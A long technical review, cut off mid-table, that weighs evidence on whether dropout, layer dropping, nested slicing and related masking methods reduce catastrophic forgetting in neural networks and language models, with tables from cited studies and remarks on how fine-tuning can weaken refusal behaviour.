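In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained networks on one task and then on another, using three pairs of tasks: handwritten digits before and after a fixed shuffling of the pixels, reviews of two kinds of product, and a dissimilar pair of digits and reviews. For each method, they trained 25 networks with random settings and compared the best trade-offs between old-task and new-task error. Dropout gave the best trade-offs on all three pairs. Because this comparison accounts for how much each network learned, slower learning alone does not explain the result.

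Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a very large effect of dropout on forgetting in 2020. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on five tasks in turn, with five passes over each. Every task used the MNIST digits with the pixels in a different fixed order, and the drop rate was 0.5. The table gives accuracy on each task after training on all five. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

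| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| Dropout and a falling learning rate | 88.2% | 90.3% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| All five tasks trained together | 93.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.4% |

With dropout, accuracy was 27.6 points higher on the first task and 2.5 points lower on the last. But in the runs with dropout, and only in those, Mirzadeh and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by 0.8 after each task, so the fifth task trained at about 41% of the first task's rate. They write that this decay "helps network stability dramatically". A falling learning rate would also be expected to raise accuracy on early tasks and lower it on late ones, as in the table. They also copied the other rows from an earlier paper, so further settings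 may have differed.

Their longer experiment also doesn't separate the effects of dropout and decay. After 20 tasks, a network with 256 units per layer had an average accuracy of 78.7% with both and 59.2% with neither. They report no runs with dropout alone or decay alone.

### Separate pathways

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the result to separate pathways. If dropout leads a network to use different units for different tasks, training on a new task will leave the old task's units mostly unchanged. They start from the variance that masking adds to a unit's input, the quantity behind the penalty derived earlier, and note that it is small when the probability of keeping a unit is close to 0 or 1. However, the experimenter fixes that probability, so training can reduce the variance only by shrinking weights or making units less active. That would make activity sparser but would not by itself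 assign different units to different tasks.

The direct evidence is a count of how often each of the 100 first-layer units was active on each task's validation images. Without dropout, almost every unit was active on every task. With dropout, many units were active on some tasks and inactive on others, and only a few were always active. The pattern for the first task also looked much the same after the fifth task as after the first.

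This fits the explanation but does not establish it. Mirzadeh and colleagues show the comparison over time only for the network with dropout, and its falling learning rate would also help keep the pattern stable. They also did not switch off one task's units to check that the other tasks kept working.

Separating tasks into different units is also harder in language models. Shuffling the pixels gives each task a very different input, whereas fine-tuning text shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with pretraining text, so many of the same units will be active on both. To protect old abilities, dropout would have to steer the new task away from the units those abilities use, but its random masks are chosen without regard to which units these are.

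Some forgetting may happen outside the hidden units. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of it to the output embeddings, the vectors that a model compares with its final hidden vector to score each possible next token. The researchers froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text.

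The proposed remedy changes a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus this constant, so a weight with tiny gradients can still change a lot. Raising the constant for the output layer alone removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters; the eighth setting was unstable. Masks inside the feed-forward blocks do not act on the output embeddings, so they would not prevent this damage even if they separated the pathways there perfectly. The finding applies mainly when the new text leaves out much of the vocabulary, as when a model trains on another language.

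### Spare capacity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a different explanation. A large network trained without dropout tends to overfit, so the best network for one task may be fairly small and have little room for a second. Dropout makes a larger network usable and keeps the first task from using more of it than necessary, which leaves spare units for the second task.

Spare capacity explains at most part of why dropout reduces forgetting. If it were the full explanation, the best networks trained with dropout would be larger than the best networks trained without it. On the dissimilar pair of tasks, they were mostly smaller, and they still had a better trade-off between performance on the old and new tasks.

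This argument for dropout is even weaker in fine-tuning, because the model's size is already fixed. A shortage of capacity can cause forgetting. Marek and colleagues, for example, could not teach Spanish to a small English model without damaging it, even with replay. But dropout adds no units, and it may use up existing ones by spreading each new skill over more of them. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments, fewer units remained free as the number of tasks grew.

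### Flatter minima

The third explanation concerns the shape of the loss. Suppose a model has reached a minimum of the old task's loss at weights $\theta_0$, and later training changes the weights by $\Delta$. The gradient of the old loss is zero at the minimum, so to second order

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\Delta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

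where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, the steepest curvature in any direction. Halving the curvature halves the bound on forgetting, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses these two factors to explain why dropout, a decaying learning rate and changes in batch size can reduce forgetting: they widen the minima or bring the minima of successive tasks closer together.

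The curvature $H$ in the formula is that of the old loss at the point where fine-tuning begins, so dropout that starts with fine-tuning cannot change it. Such dropout can affect only $\Delta$, and ordinary dropout pulls weights towards zero, which gives no reason to expect a smaller change. Mirzadeh and colleagues used dropout on every task, so it could have flattened each task's loss before the next one began. The flatness argument therefore offers little support for using dropout to protect what a model already knows, though it does support using dropout to make a new skill last through later training.

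In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) report evidence that flatness matters in large language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instructions and then continued training copies of it on other datasets. MMLU accuracy was 40.5% after Alpaca, 33.5% after further training on the reasoning dataset Open-Platypus, and 23.3% after training on a text-simplification task. Their measures of sharpness rose in the same order. The comparison covers only three models, and the sharpness scores differed by a few per cent.

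They then used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are moved slightly in the worst direction:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Each step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The scores below are averages over general tests of knowledge, understanding and reasoning:

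| Model | After Alpaca | After Open-Platypus, ordinary training | After Open-Platypus, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31.7% | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.9% | 45.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61.5% | 52.2% | 62.0% |

SAM prevented all of the average loss in the two larger models, while the smallest had nothing to lose. But each SAM step needs two gradient computations, so Li and colleagues trained with SAM for one pass over the data and with the ordinary method for two. This equalises the computation but not the amount learned, so part of the benefit may come from shorter training.

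Flat-LoRA, a form of LoRA that also seeks flat minima, reduced forgetting much less. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), its best setting improved accuracy on the old domain by only about 0.7 points, less than any other method compared. Neither study tested dropout. Even if flatness reduces forgetting, it is unclear whether a drop rate of 0.05 or 0.1 would flatten the loss enough to matter.

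### Dropout before the damaging run

The most informative experiments on language models are Feng and colleagues' three-stage experiments from 2026. They pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on about 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text, respectively. They then trained the models on music texts or instructions to give them a target ability, and finally damaged that ability with standard fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of other material.

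They applied dropout only in the second stage, at rates of 0.02 and 0.05, to the embeddings, the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the residual path. After the third stage they measured the loss on held-out data from all three. For the smaller model they combined the drop rates with five learning rates and three batch sizes, then fine-tuned every resulting model at several learning rates to compare frontiers. The test on the larger model was much narrower, with 12 second-stage runs, all on music.

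They also varied whether the pretraining data included some of the second-stage data. The next table shows what dropout and replay added on top of this mixing:

| Added in the second stage | Target ability, 135M | Target ability, 1B | Loss on web text, 135M | Loss on web text, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Better | Better | Better | Worse in many runs |
| Replay of web text | Better | Little change | Better | Same or slightly better |

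Dropout made the target ability more durable at both model sizes, with and without mixing. For the larger model without mixing, dropout moved the frontier well beyond the baseline, while replay had little effect. Mixing, dropout and replay together preserved the music ability best. The differences between methods appeared after 6% of the third stage and lasted to the end, so they do not depend on the exact length of the final fine-tuning.

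These results are consistent in direction, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Feng and colleagues plot them as curves without giving numerical values, and the settings they list for the larger model include only one random seed. Testing two drop rates also gave dropout more chances of a lucky result than the baseline without dropout had.

The gain may also begin before the third stage. The second stage could last for up to 2 billion tokens on a dataset of about 300 million, nearly seven passes, which is enough repetition for dropout to help with overfitting. A model that starts the third stage with a lower loss on music can end it with a lower loss even if it forgets just as much. Feng and colleagues rule out this explanation for mixing by showing that the losses before the third stage were almost equal, but they do not report the same check for dropout.

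#### The loss on web text

The third stage used no dropout, so the study mainly shows whether dropout helps a model retain a new ability through later training. Its only evidence on whether dropout protects what the model knew before is the loss on web text, which gave conflicting results for the two model sizes.

Feng and colleagues attribute the worse results at 1 billion parameters to poor tuning of the drop rate. That is possible, but rates of 0.02 and 0.05 are already low, and they helped the smaller model. Masking may instead have spread the music ability over units needed for web text, or changed the pretrained weights just to make the network robust to the masks. Measuring the web-text loss immediately after the second stage would show whether the damage happened there or in the final fine-tuning.

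#### Why mixing works, and why dropout needs another explanation

Feng and colleagues support the benefit of mixing with a theory of a two-layer linear network. In simplified form, the network represents each feature by a product $ab$, with one number from each layer. If the correct value is $\sigma$ and the inputs have variance $v$ along that feature, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}v(ab-\sigma)^2$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the two numbers by

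$$\delta a = -\eta\,v\,(ab-\sigma)\,b, \qquad \delta b = -\eta\,v\,(ab-\sigma)\,a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, neither can change, so a feature that is absent at the start of the second stage never appears during that stage. The network then has to learn music by altering features that it also uses for other text. Mixing music into pretraining creates a separate feature for music. Chemistry texts in the third stage do not activate that feature, so $v = 0$ and the feature does not change.

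This is a version of the separate-pathways explanation in which the pathway comes from the pretraining data. Dropout in the second stage could not create the pathway, because masking a feature of strength zero leaves it at zero. The theory therefore does not explain why dropout gave a benefit beyond that of mixing. Feng and colleagues suggest that dropout may produce more distributed representations, which would be harder for later training to overwrite. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their model-editing results, but neither explanation has been tested.

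A further experiment, without dropout, suggests that the theory carries over to larger models. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on chemistry and measured forgetting by how much its loss rose on examples from its earlier instruction training. The loss rose about a quarter as much on examples familiar to the original base model as on unfamiliar ones with the same loss before the chemistry training.

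### Dropout during the damaging run

The most direct evidence on protecting a large model's existing abilities comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for up to 16 passes over 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. They measured learning by the share of Python problems the model solved, and forgetting by its average score on three tests of common sense and school science. In some runs of full fine-tuning, they masked attention weights at a rate of 0.05 or 0.1.

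The models with dropout learned as much and forgot as much as those without it. LoRA with a high rank of 256 learned about as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less, so some of the forgetting was avoidable.

This result counts against the idea that any dropout in fine-tuning will protect a model from forgetting. However, it concerns only attention masks, which leave every feed-forward unit active. In pretraining experiments by Gao and colleagues, feed-forward masks improved benchmark scores and attention masks did not, so the two may also affect forgetting differently. Biderman and colleagues tried only two rates and reported the result as curves.

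The other direct test, a small digit experiment by Lee and colleagues, did mask hidden units, and forgetting increased with dropout. Neither test showed any protection against forgetting. The studies with better results had used dropout before the training run that caused the forgetting began.

### Very large dropout in vision models

Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, used a far higher rate to make better use of the features a pretrained network already contains. They masked 90% of the final hidden vector in image classifiers. Residual connections make this vector a sum of every block's contribution, so a single mask affects features from the whole depth of the network.

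The mask was meant to make the classifier rely on many features at once. Suppose several features each predict the label perfectly. Once the classifier has learned to use one of them, the loss is near zero, so further training does little to teach it the others. If that feature is missing from later data, the classifier fails. A mask that hides most features at every step trains the classifier to use all of them.

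Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned a ResNet50 with 25 million parameters and a vision transformer with 304 million on four collections of images. Each collection has four styles, such as photographs and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. At a drop rate of 90%, average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.0% for the ResNet and from 70.5% to 71.4% for the transformer. For the ResNet, the averages at other rates were:

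| Drop rate on the final hidden vector | Average accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 74.0% |
| 95% | 73.5% |

The benefit depended on pretraining. When Zhang and Bottou trained the same kind of network from random weights, the best drop rate was about zero, and rates above 50% hurt performance. A 90% drop rate improved a ResNet with simpler pretraining by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the one with more varied pretraining. They conclude that fine-tuning at these rates can use existing features but cannot easily create new ones.

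These accuracies all measure the new task in a new style. Zhang and Bottou did not test whether the networks could still classify the images they had been pretrained on. A network that uses more of its pretrained features may keep them intact or alter them for the new task. Zhang and Bottou expected the method to be useful for larger foundation models, but later experiments on forgetting in language models used much lower rates, such as 0.02 and 0.05 in the work of Feng and colleagues.

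### MacDrop

MacDrop applies dropout to a tiny number of frozen pretrained weights in a language model. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) bases the method on the observation that many models depend heavily on a few feed-forward units in one early layer. These units have extremely large activations on the token that marks the start of a text. In Llama-3-8B, they are in the second of 32 layers, and the input weights of the top five make up about 0.0005% of the model.

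Setting those weights to zero cut Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five common-sense and reading tests from 73.0% to 39.4%. Setting all the other weights in the same two matrices to zero instead lowered accuracy to 71.0%.

MacDrop fine-tunes the model with an adapter while randomly masking individual weights of the top five units. The drop rate starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to zero, and the original weights return after each step. The aim is to make the model less dependent on these few weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Alpaca-style instructions for three passes, using LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately. They then tested the models with and without the weights of the top three units:

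| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy, top three units removed |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| LoRA with MacDrop | 76.5% | 47.7% |
| DoRA | 76.1% | 40.3% |
| DoRA with MacDrop | 76.4% | 72.7% |

With DoRA, the adapter learned to make up for almost everything the missing units had done, which is good evidence that masking can create a backup for a pretrained function. The intact model gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points. On a set of long-document tasks, MacDrop raised the average from 39.0 to 40.5 with LoRA and from 39.1 to 39.5 with DoRA.

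None of this measures forgetting well. All the fine-tuned models scored higher than the untuned one on the five tests, so on average there was no loss for MacDrop to prevent. Robustness to deleting three units is also different from robustness to further fine-tuning, which changes many weights at once.

The experiments do suggest a risk in ordinary unit masking. When Oh and colleagues applied dropout at a constant rate to all the weights in the two matrices, or to all except the largest, no rate beat fine-tuning without dropout. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping only the largest unit in that layer nearly restored normal performance, so most of the layer's effect may come from this one unit. Masking the layer's intermediate vector at a rate of 0.1 would remove that unit from the first token in one pass out of ten. Leaving this layer unmasked is a simple precaution,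 though its effect on forgetting is untested.

Models differ in how much they depend on such units. Gemma 2 performed almost as well after Oh and colleagues removed them, probably because of its extra normalisation steps. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model was also more robust to their removal than its smaller version. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout combined with longer pretraining may be the reason, but they did not test this.

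### Larger models and safety behaviour

Among studies from 2025 and 2026, Feng and colleagues appear to have used the largest model, at 1 billion parameters, to test whether dropout reduces forgetting. Other methods of reducing forgetting have been tested more on larger models. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate between English and other languages. Standard fine-tuning on Spanish lowered its average score on general tests by 11.0 points, from 66.8. EWC kept the drop close to zero, while LoRA, mixing in other data and merging the old and new weights each prevented part of it.

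In the digit experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues, EWC barely improved on ordinary training, while dropout with a falling learning rate did far better. The ranking of methods on small networks is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on large language models.

Safety behaviour suits such tests because developers usually add it after pretraining and later fine-tuning can weaken it. Thede and colleagues found that it weakened even after direct preference optimisation, which aims to improve a model's answers by training it on pairs of better and worse ones. Llama models' scores for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1% and Qwen models' by 1.1%.

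None of the dropout studies described here measured refusals or other safety behaviour. Feng and colleagues used Tülu 3, an instruction dataset that includes safety examples, but only to test mixing. Their three-stage design would be well suited to testing whether refusals trained with dropout last better through later fine-tuning. One could train a model to refuse unsafe requests with and without dropout, fine-tune both versions on harmless data without dropout, and compare their refusals at equal loss on that data. Using dropout only in the last stage would instead test whether it preserves refusals the model has already learned. If dropout makes trained behaviour more durable, it could also make unwanted behaviour harder to remove, so the same test should include a behaviour that the developer later tries to correct.

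## Evidence on layer dropping and forgetting

Very little direct evidence shows whether layer dropping during fine-tuning protects a language model's earlier abilities. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fine-tuned a large language model with and without randomly dropped layers and compared the results on earlier tasks, and none appears to have measured refusals. Elhoushi and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their 2026 pretraining study, and the DropPEFT experiments tested only the new tasks.

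The closest result comes from a side comparison in Woo and colleagues' work on DropBP. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with layers dropped from the forward pass, and it then did worse than the untuned model on common-sense questions outside the training data. This suggests that dropping layers can cause forgetting, but the comparison was small and tested only one drop rate.

The remaining evidence comes from studies with a different goal, usually to train a model that still works when some of its layers or units are missing. These studies are useful here because most also report the full-size model's scores before and after the extra training.

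### LayerSkip

LayerSkip speeds up text generation through self-speculative decoding, using the model's early layers to write the drafts. To make the early layers good enough for this, Elhoushi and colleagues changed training in two ways. They dropped layers at random, with a separate draw for each sequence, no inverse scaling and a rate that rose with depth:

$$p_\ell = p_{\max}\left(2^{\ell/(L-1)} - 1\right)$$

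The drop rate is zero in the first layer and $p_{\max}$ in the last. At $p_{\max} = 0.1$, a 32-layer model skips 1.4 layers per pass on average, and about 23% of passes run every layer. This is mild by the standards of the pretraining studies.

They also added an early-exit loss, which sends the hidden vectors from intermediate layers straight to the model's output layer and penalises errors in the resulting predictions:

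$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} w_\ell\,\text{CE}\big(g(x_{\ell+1}),\,y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the output layer, CE is the usual next-token loss, and the weights $w_\ell$ sum to one and are larger for later layers. Only some exits are active at each step.

With these changes, they continued pretraining two Llama 2 models on 52 billion tokens of text and code, and later Llama 3 8B on 419 billion tokens. The highest drop rate was 0.1 for all three models. They also trained Llama 3.2 1B this way. The table gives scores with every layer running, before and after the continued pretraining. TriviaQA, like NaturalQuestions, tests factual recall.

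| Full-depth result | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.0 → 43.1 | 55.2 → 53.7 | 66.5 → 60.5 | 31.2 → 24.8 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 → 56.8 | 66.2 → 66.3 | 65.5 → 62.5 | 36.1 → 31.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | 25.1 → 23.2 | 31.5 → 31.8 | 30.3 → 27.5 | 11.9 → 9.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 → 56.6 | 60.1 → 60.3 | 60.0 → 59.2 | 47.2 → 45.5 |
| Wikipedia perplexity (lower is better) | 4.32 → 4.30 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 8.52 → 8.38 |

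MMLU scores fell in all four models, and in the smallest they fell to the level of guessing. Mathematics scores on GSM8K also fell, from 54.2% to 45.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 14.3% to 12.2% for Llama 2 7B. Common-sense scores hardly changed in the three larger models. Perplexity on Wikipedia stayed level or improved, so tracking only the loss on general text would not have revealed the declines.

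The LayerSkip paper describes the Llama 2 models' loss of full-depth accuracy as minimal. In a 2026 study with the same first author, Elhoushi and colleagues call the degradation "non-negligible". The Llama 3 results support the later description.

#### Other possible causes

Layer dropping may not have caused these losses. They are measured against the original models, and training on hundreds of billions of tokens from a different mixture can lower benchmark scores on its own. A fair control would be a copy trained on the same new tokens without dropping.

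The early-exit loss is another possible cause, since it competes with the ordinary loss for the same parameters. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying it at every layer and every step reduced the full model's accuracy, so they activate only some exits at a time. The competition remains strong even so, because their settings for Llama 2 7B give the final layer's loss only a third more weight than the previous layer's when both are active.

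Their own explanation for the larger losses in Llama 3 also concerns the exits. Before the extra training, predicting Wikipedia text from the middle layer gave a perplexity of 1,900 in Llama 2 7B and about 110,000 in Llama 3 8B. Making Llama 3's middle layers usable therefore required much larger changes, which may have disturbed the last layers.

Four runs on the same data would separate these causes: one with layer dropping, one with the exit loss, one with both and one with neither. The LayerSkip experiments include part of this comparison, but for models trained from scratch, which have no earlier abilities to lose. Full-depth accuracy in those models was slightly lower on some tasks and higher on others.

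#### The fine-tuning runs

LayerSkip's two fine-tuning experiments have a proper control, but they measure performance only on the new task. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on 5.2 billion tokens of code, again with a maximum drop rate of 0.1. At full depth, the resulting model did about as well on two coding tests as one trained on the same amount of code without LayerSkip.

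In the other experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands from the TOPv2 dataset. The highest drop rate was 0.2. The full model produced an exactly correct command 82.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This experiment also used the exit loss, at a higher weight than in the continued pretraining, so the three-point difference may not come from dropping layers. Whatever the cause, any comparison of forgetting would have to account for the model having learned less.

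### Keeping skills at full depth and with layers missing

Retention can mean that the full model still does what it did before, or that a shortened version of it does. LayerSkip moved these two in opposite directions. The next table gives MMLU accuracy with all layers and with only the first half of them:

| Model | All layers, before | All layers, after | Half the layers, before | Half the layers, after |
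|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.2 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 60.5 | 27.6 | 38.1 |

In Llama 3 8B, the gap between the full and half-depth models narrowed from 38.9 to 22.4 points. More than a third of the narrowing came from a drop in the full model's score. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of retention unless the full model's score has also held steady.

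Multiple-choice tests also overstate how well shortened models perform, since the model only has to pick one correct token from a few options. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, Llama 2 7B running with half its layers scored 0.6% before LayerSkip training and 11.8% after it, still far below the full model's 56.8%.

Only the full-depth scores matter to someone who will run every layer. If the shortened model will produce answers by itself, it needs its own tests, including for refusals, because a model that refuses reliably at full depth may not do so with half its layers missing. Self-speculative decoding avoids this problem because the full model checks every drafted token.

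### Nested slices instead of random masks

Another group of methods trains one model to work at several sizes. *LLAMAFLEX* (Cai, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) describes MatFormer, a 2023 design in which the smaller models are slices of the larger one's intermediate dimension in the feed-forward blocks. Each slice contains the first units in a fixed order, so each smaller model is part of every larger one. MatFormer doesn't change the number of layers. LlamaFlex starts from a pretrained model and extends the idea to attention heads, the hidden vector and whole layers.

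A nested mask of width $k$ keeps unit $j$ if $j \le k$. If training uses width $k$ with probability $q_k$, the chance that unit $j$ runs is

$$P(\text{unit } j \text{ runs}) = \sum_{k \ge j} q_k$$

Suppose training uses widths of 25, 50, 75 and 100% equally often. The first quarter of the units then runs in every pass and the last quarter in one pass out of four. Random masking with the same average width would run each unit in 62.5% of passes.

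Random masking prevents a unit from relying on any particular other unit, whereas nested masking lets it rely on every unit ranked above it, because those units are always present when it runs. The highest-ranked units can therefore stay as dependent on each other under nested masking as they were after pretraining.

For the full-size model, it matters even more that training includes the complete network as one of the sizes. LlamaFlex trains the complete network on a quarter of the tokens, whereas random dropping in the earlier 32-layer example runs it in about 3% of passes.

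#### LlamaFlex

Cai and colleagues ranked the units, attention heads and hidden-vector entries of Llama 3.1 8B by the size of their activations on a small sample of text, then reordered the weights so that the most important came first. A small trainable network, the router, chose the dimensions and layers for target sizes of 25, 50, 75 and 100%. They trained the model and the router together on 60.4 billion tokens, about 15 billion for each size.

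Early in training, the router's choices are partly random, which resembles layer dropping. The randomness then fades until each size has a fixed architecture. The 75% model ended up with all 32 layers, the 50% model with 30 and the 25% model with 18. The four sizes, including the full model, lack four layers on average, about as many as random dropping would remove at a rate of 0.125. But most of the missing layers are in the 25% model, which always lacks the same 14.

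LlamaFlex adds small networks that learn how to rescale and shift each block's output for each width, rather than using fixed inverse scaling. In a short test of 800 training steps, these networks lowered the validation loss of the 50% model from 2.54 to 2.41 and left the full model's loss unchanged at 1.88.

The full-size model came out slightly worse than the original Llama:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaFlex, full size | LlamaFlex, 50% |
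|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.8 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| LAMBADA | 72.9 | 72.8 | 66.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.0 | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| Average | 76.4 | 75.4 | 70.6 |

Nearly two thirds of the average loss comes from HellaSwag. As with LayerSkip, no control model was trained on the same tokens at full size throughout. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so Cai and colleagues used a proprietary dataset. The change of data could account for a loss of this size.

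#### Nemotron Elastic

Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach in *Nemotron Elastic* to a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia reasoning model that combines attention with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a fixed-size memory. They trained it on 110 billion tokens to work at 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters. Their router can narrow the network and skip layers, starting with those whose removal changes the model's predictions least.

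At full size, the average over six reasoning and knowledge tests was 77.4 both before and after, but individual scores changed. Scores rose in mathematics and programming, including from 72.5 to 75.8 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They fell on the two tests that depend most on knowledge, from 65.3 to 63.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 78.5 to 76.2 on MMLU-Pro.

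There is also good reason to expect retention here even without masking. At every step, the training loss was the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. Marek and colleagues found that the same kind of loss on old text nearly eliminated forgetting without any masks. Nvidia had also already used the data mixture for an earlier compressed version of the model, so training on it was unlikely to change the model's existing abilities much.

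One comparison does hold the data and the frozen copy fixed. In the last 45 billion tokens, Taghibakhshi and colleagues gave the full-size network either a third or a half of the training examples, with the rest going to the smaller slices:

| 12-billion-parameter model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5 | 65.3 | 97.5 |
| Full size on half of the examples | 75.8 | 63.3 | 97.7 |
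| Full size on a third of the examples | 72.3 | 61.1 | 97.3 |

Running the reduced networks more often doubled the drop on GPQA and removed the gain on AIME. They attribute this to competition between the gradients of the different sizes. But the full network was also trained directly less often, and the reduced networks varied in width as well as depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing layers. It is still the clearest sign in these studies that training a model in reduced form can make the full model lose some of its earlier performance, even when it is trained to match a frozen copy.

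#### Depth costs more than width

A follow-up gives a more direct comparison of missing layers with missing units. For Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, the starting point was a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In a preliminary test, they shrank its base version by 15%, either by removing layers or by narrowing it, and then trained both versions for 25 billion tokens to imitate the original:

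| Model | Average of nine tests | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 91.5 |
| 15% smaller, fewer layers | 74.5 | 72.7 | 64.9 | 89.2 |
| 15% smaller, narrower | 76.8 | 76.4 | 69.6 | 88.6 |

Removing layers lowered scores by 3.8 points on average and narrowing the model lowered them by 1.5, although narrowing lowered the GSM8K score slightly more. This fits the earlier argument that removing a whole layer disturbs a network more than masking units at the same rate. However, these scores are for shortened models, so they do not show how training with missing layers affects the full model.

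The final Star Elastic models all keep every layer. After 160 billion tokens of training, the full-size model averaged 65.8 over nine tests, compared with 65.0 for the original, and no test score fell by more than 1.4 points. This is the best full-size result of the three nested methods, but it is evidence about narrowing a network with a frozen copy as a guide, not about dropping layers.

### Removing layers for good

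Hu, Rosing and Zhang (2024), in *TrimLLM*, delete layers during fine-tuning and never restore them. The aim is a small, fast model for one field, such as medicine or law. After each pass over the training data, they:

1. Leave out each remaining layer in turn and measure accuracy on a small sample from the target field.
2. Delete the layer whose absence costs the least accuracy, using the size of the activations to break ties.
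3. Continue fine-tuning the shorter model.

They also freeze some layers and update those least likely to be removed, partly because updating every layer risks forgetting. Deleting one layer at a time lets the rest adjust. They report that removing many at once generally works badly.

This method removed 20 of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers for SciQ, a set of science questions, and 16 for MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with almost no loss of accuracy on either. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they keep only what is meaningful to the target field and "trade the model's generality for efficiency and specialization".

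TrimLLM's selection rule scores layers only on the target field, so it can remove a layer that is essential for translation or for refusing dangerous requests if that layer is not needed for medical questions. The damage to these other abilities could be large, since TrimLLM removed 50 to 62% of the layers, and the similar Llama-2 models that Gromov and colleagues tested collapsed on MMLU after losing about half.

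Random layer dropping doesn't permanently delete any layers, but the fine-tuning data poses a milder form of the same problem. The network is trained to work with a layer missing only on the new task. A model could learn to answer medical questions without that layer, while losing the layer, or making the changes that compensate for it, harms performance on everything else. Good accuracy on the new task with layers missing is therefore no evidence that the model kept its older abilities.

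### Which layers to spare

If some layers hold more general knowledge than others, they may deserve lower drop rates. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, looked for them in Llama-2-7B with causal tracing. This method adds noise to some of the input so that the model becomes less likely to give the correct answer. It then restores the clean hidden vector at a single layer and token position and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

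$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = p(y \mid \text{noisy input, clean vector at } t,\ell) - p(y \mid \text{noisy input})$$

Averaged over many examples, the effect was concentrated in the lower layers for common sense, mathematics and code. In versions of the model fine-tuned for mathematics or code, it shifted towards the higher layers.

Causal tracing may favour early layers, because all the later layers recompute their outputs from a clean vector restored early. A second experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA on one layer at a time using mathematics problems, is therefore more convincing. Training a high layer improved mathematics more than training a low layer, and lowered accuracy on general questions less. The effects were small, on the order of a percentage point, which is unsurprising when only one layer can change.

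They then penalised the size of the LoRA update, with full strength in the lowest third of the layers, a gradual decline in the middle third and a weak penalty in the top third. On common-sense training data, the first Llama-7B gave these results:

| Llama-7B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.8 | 41.7 |
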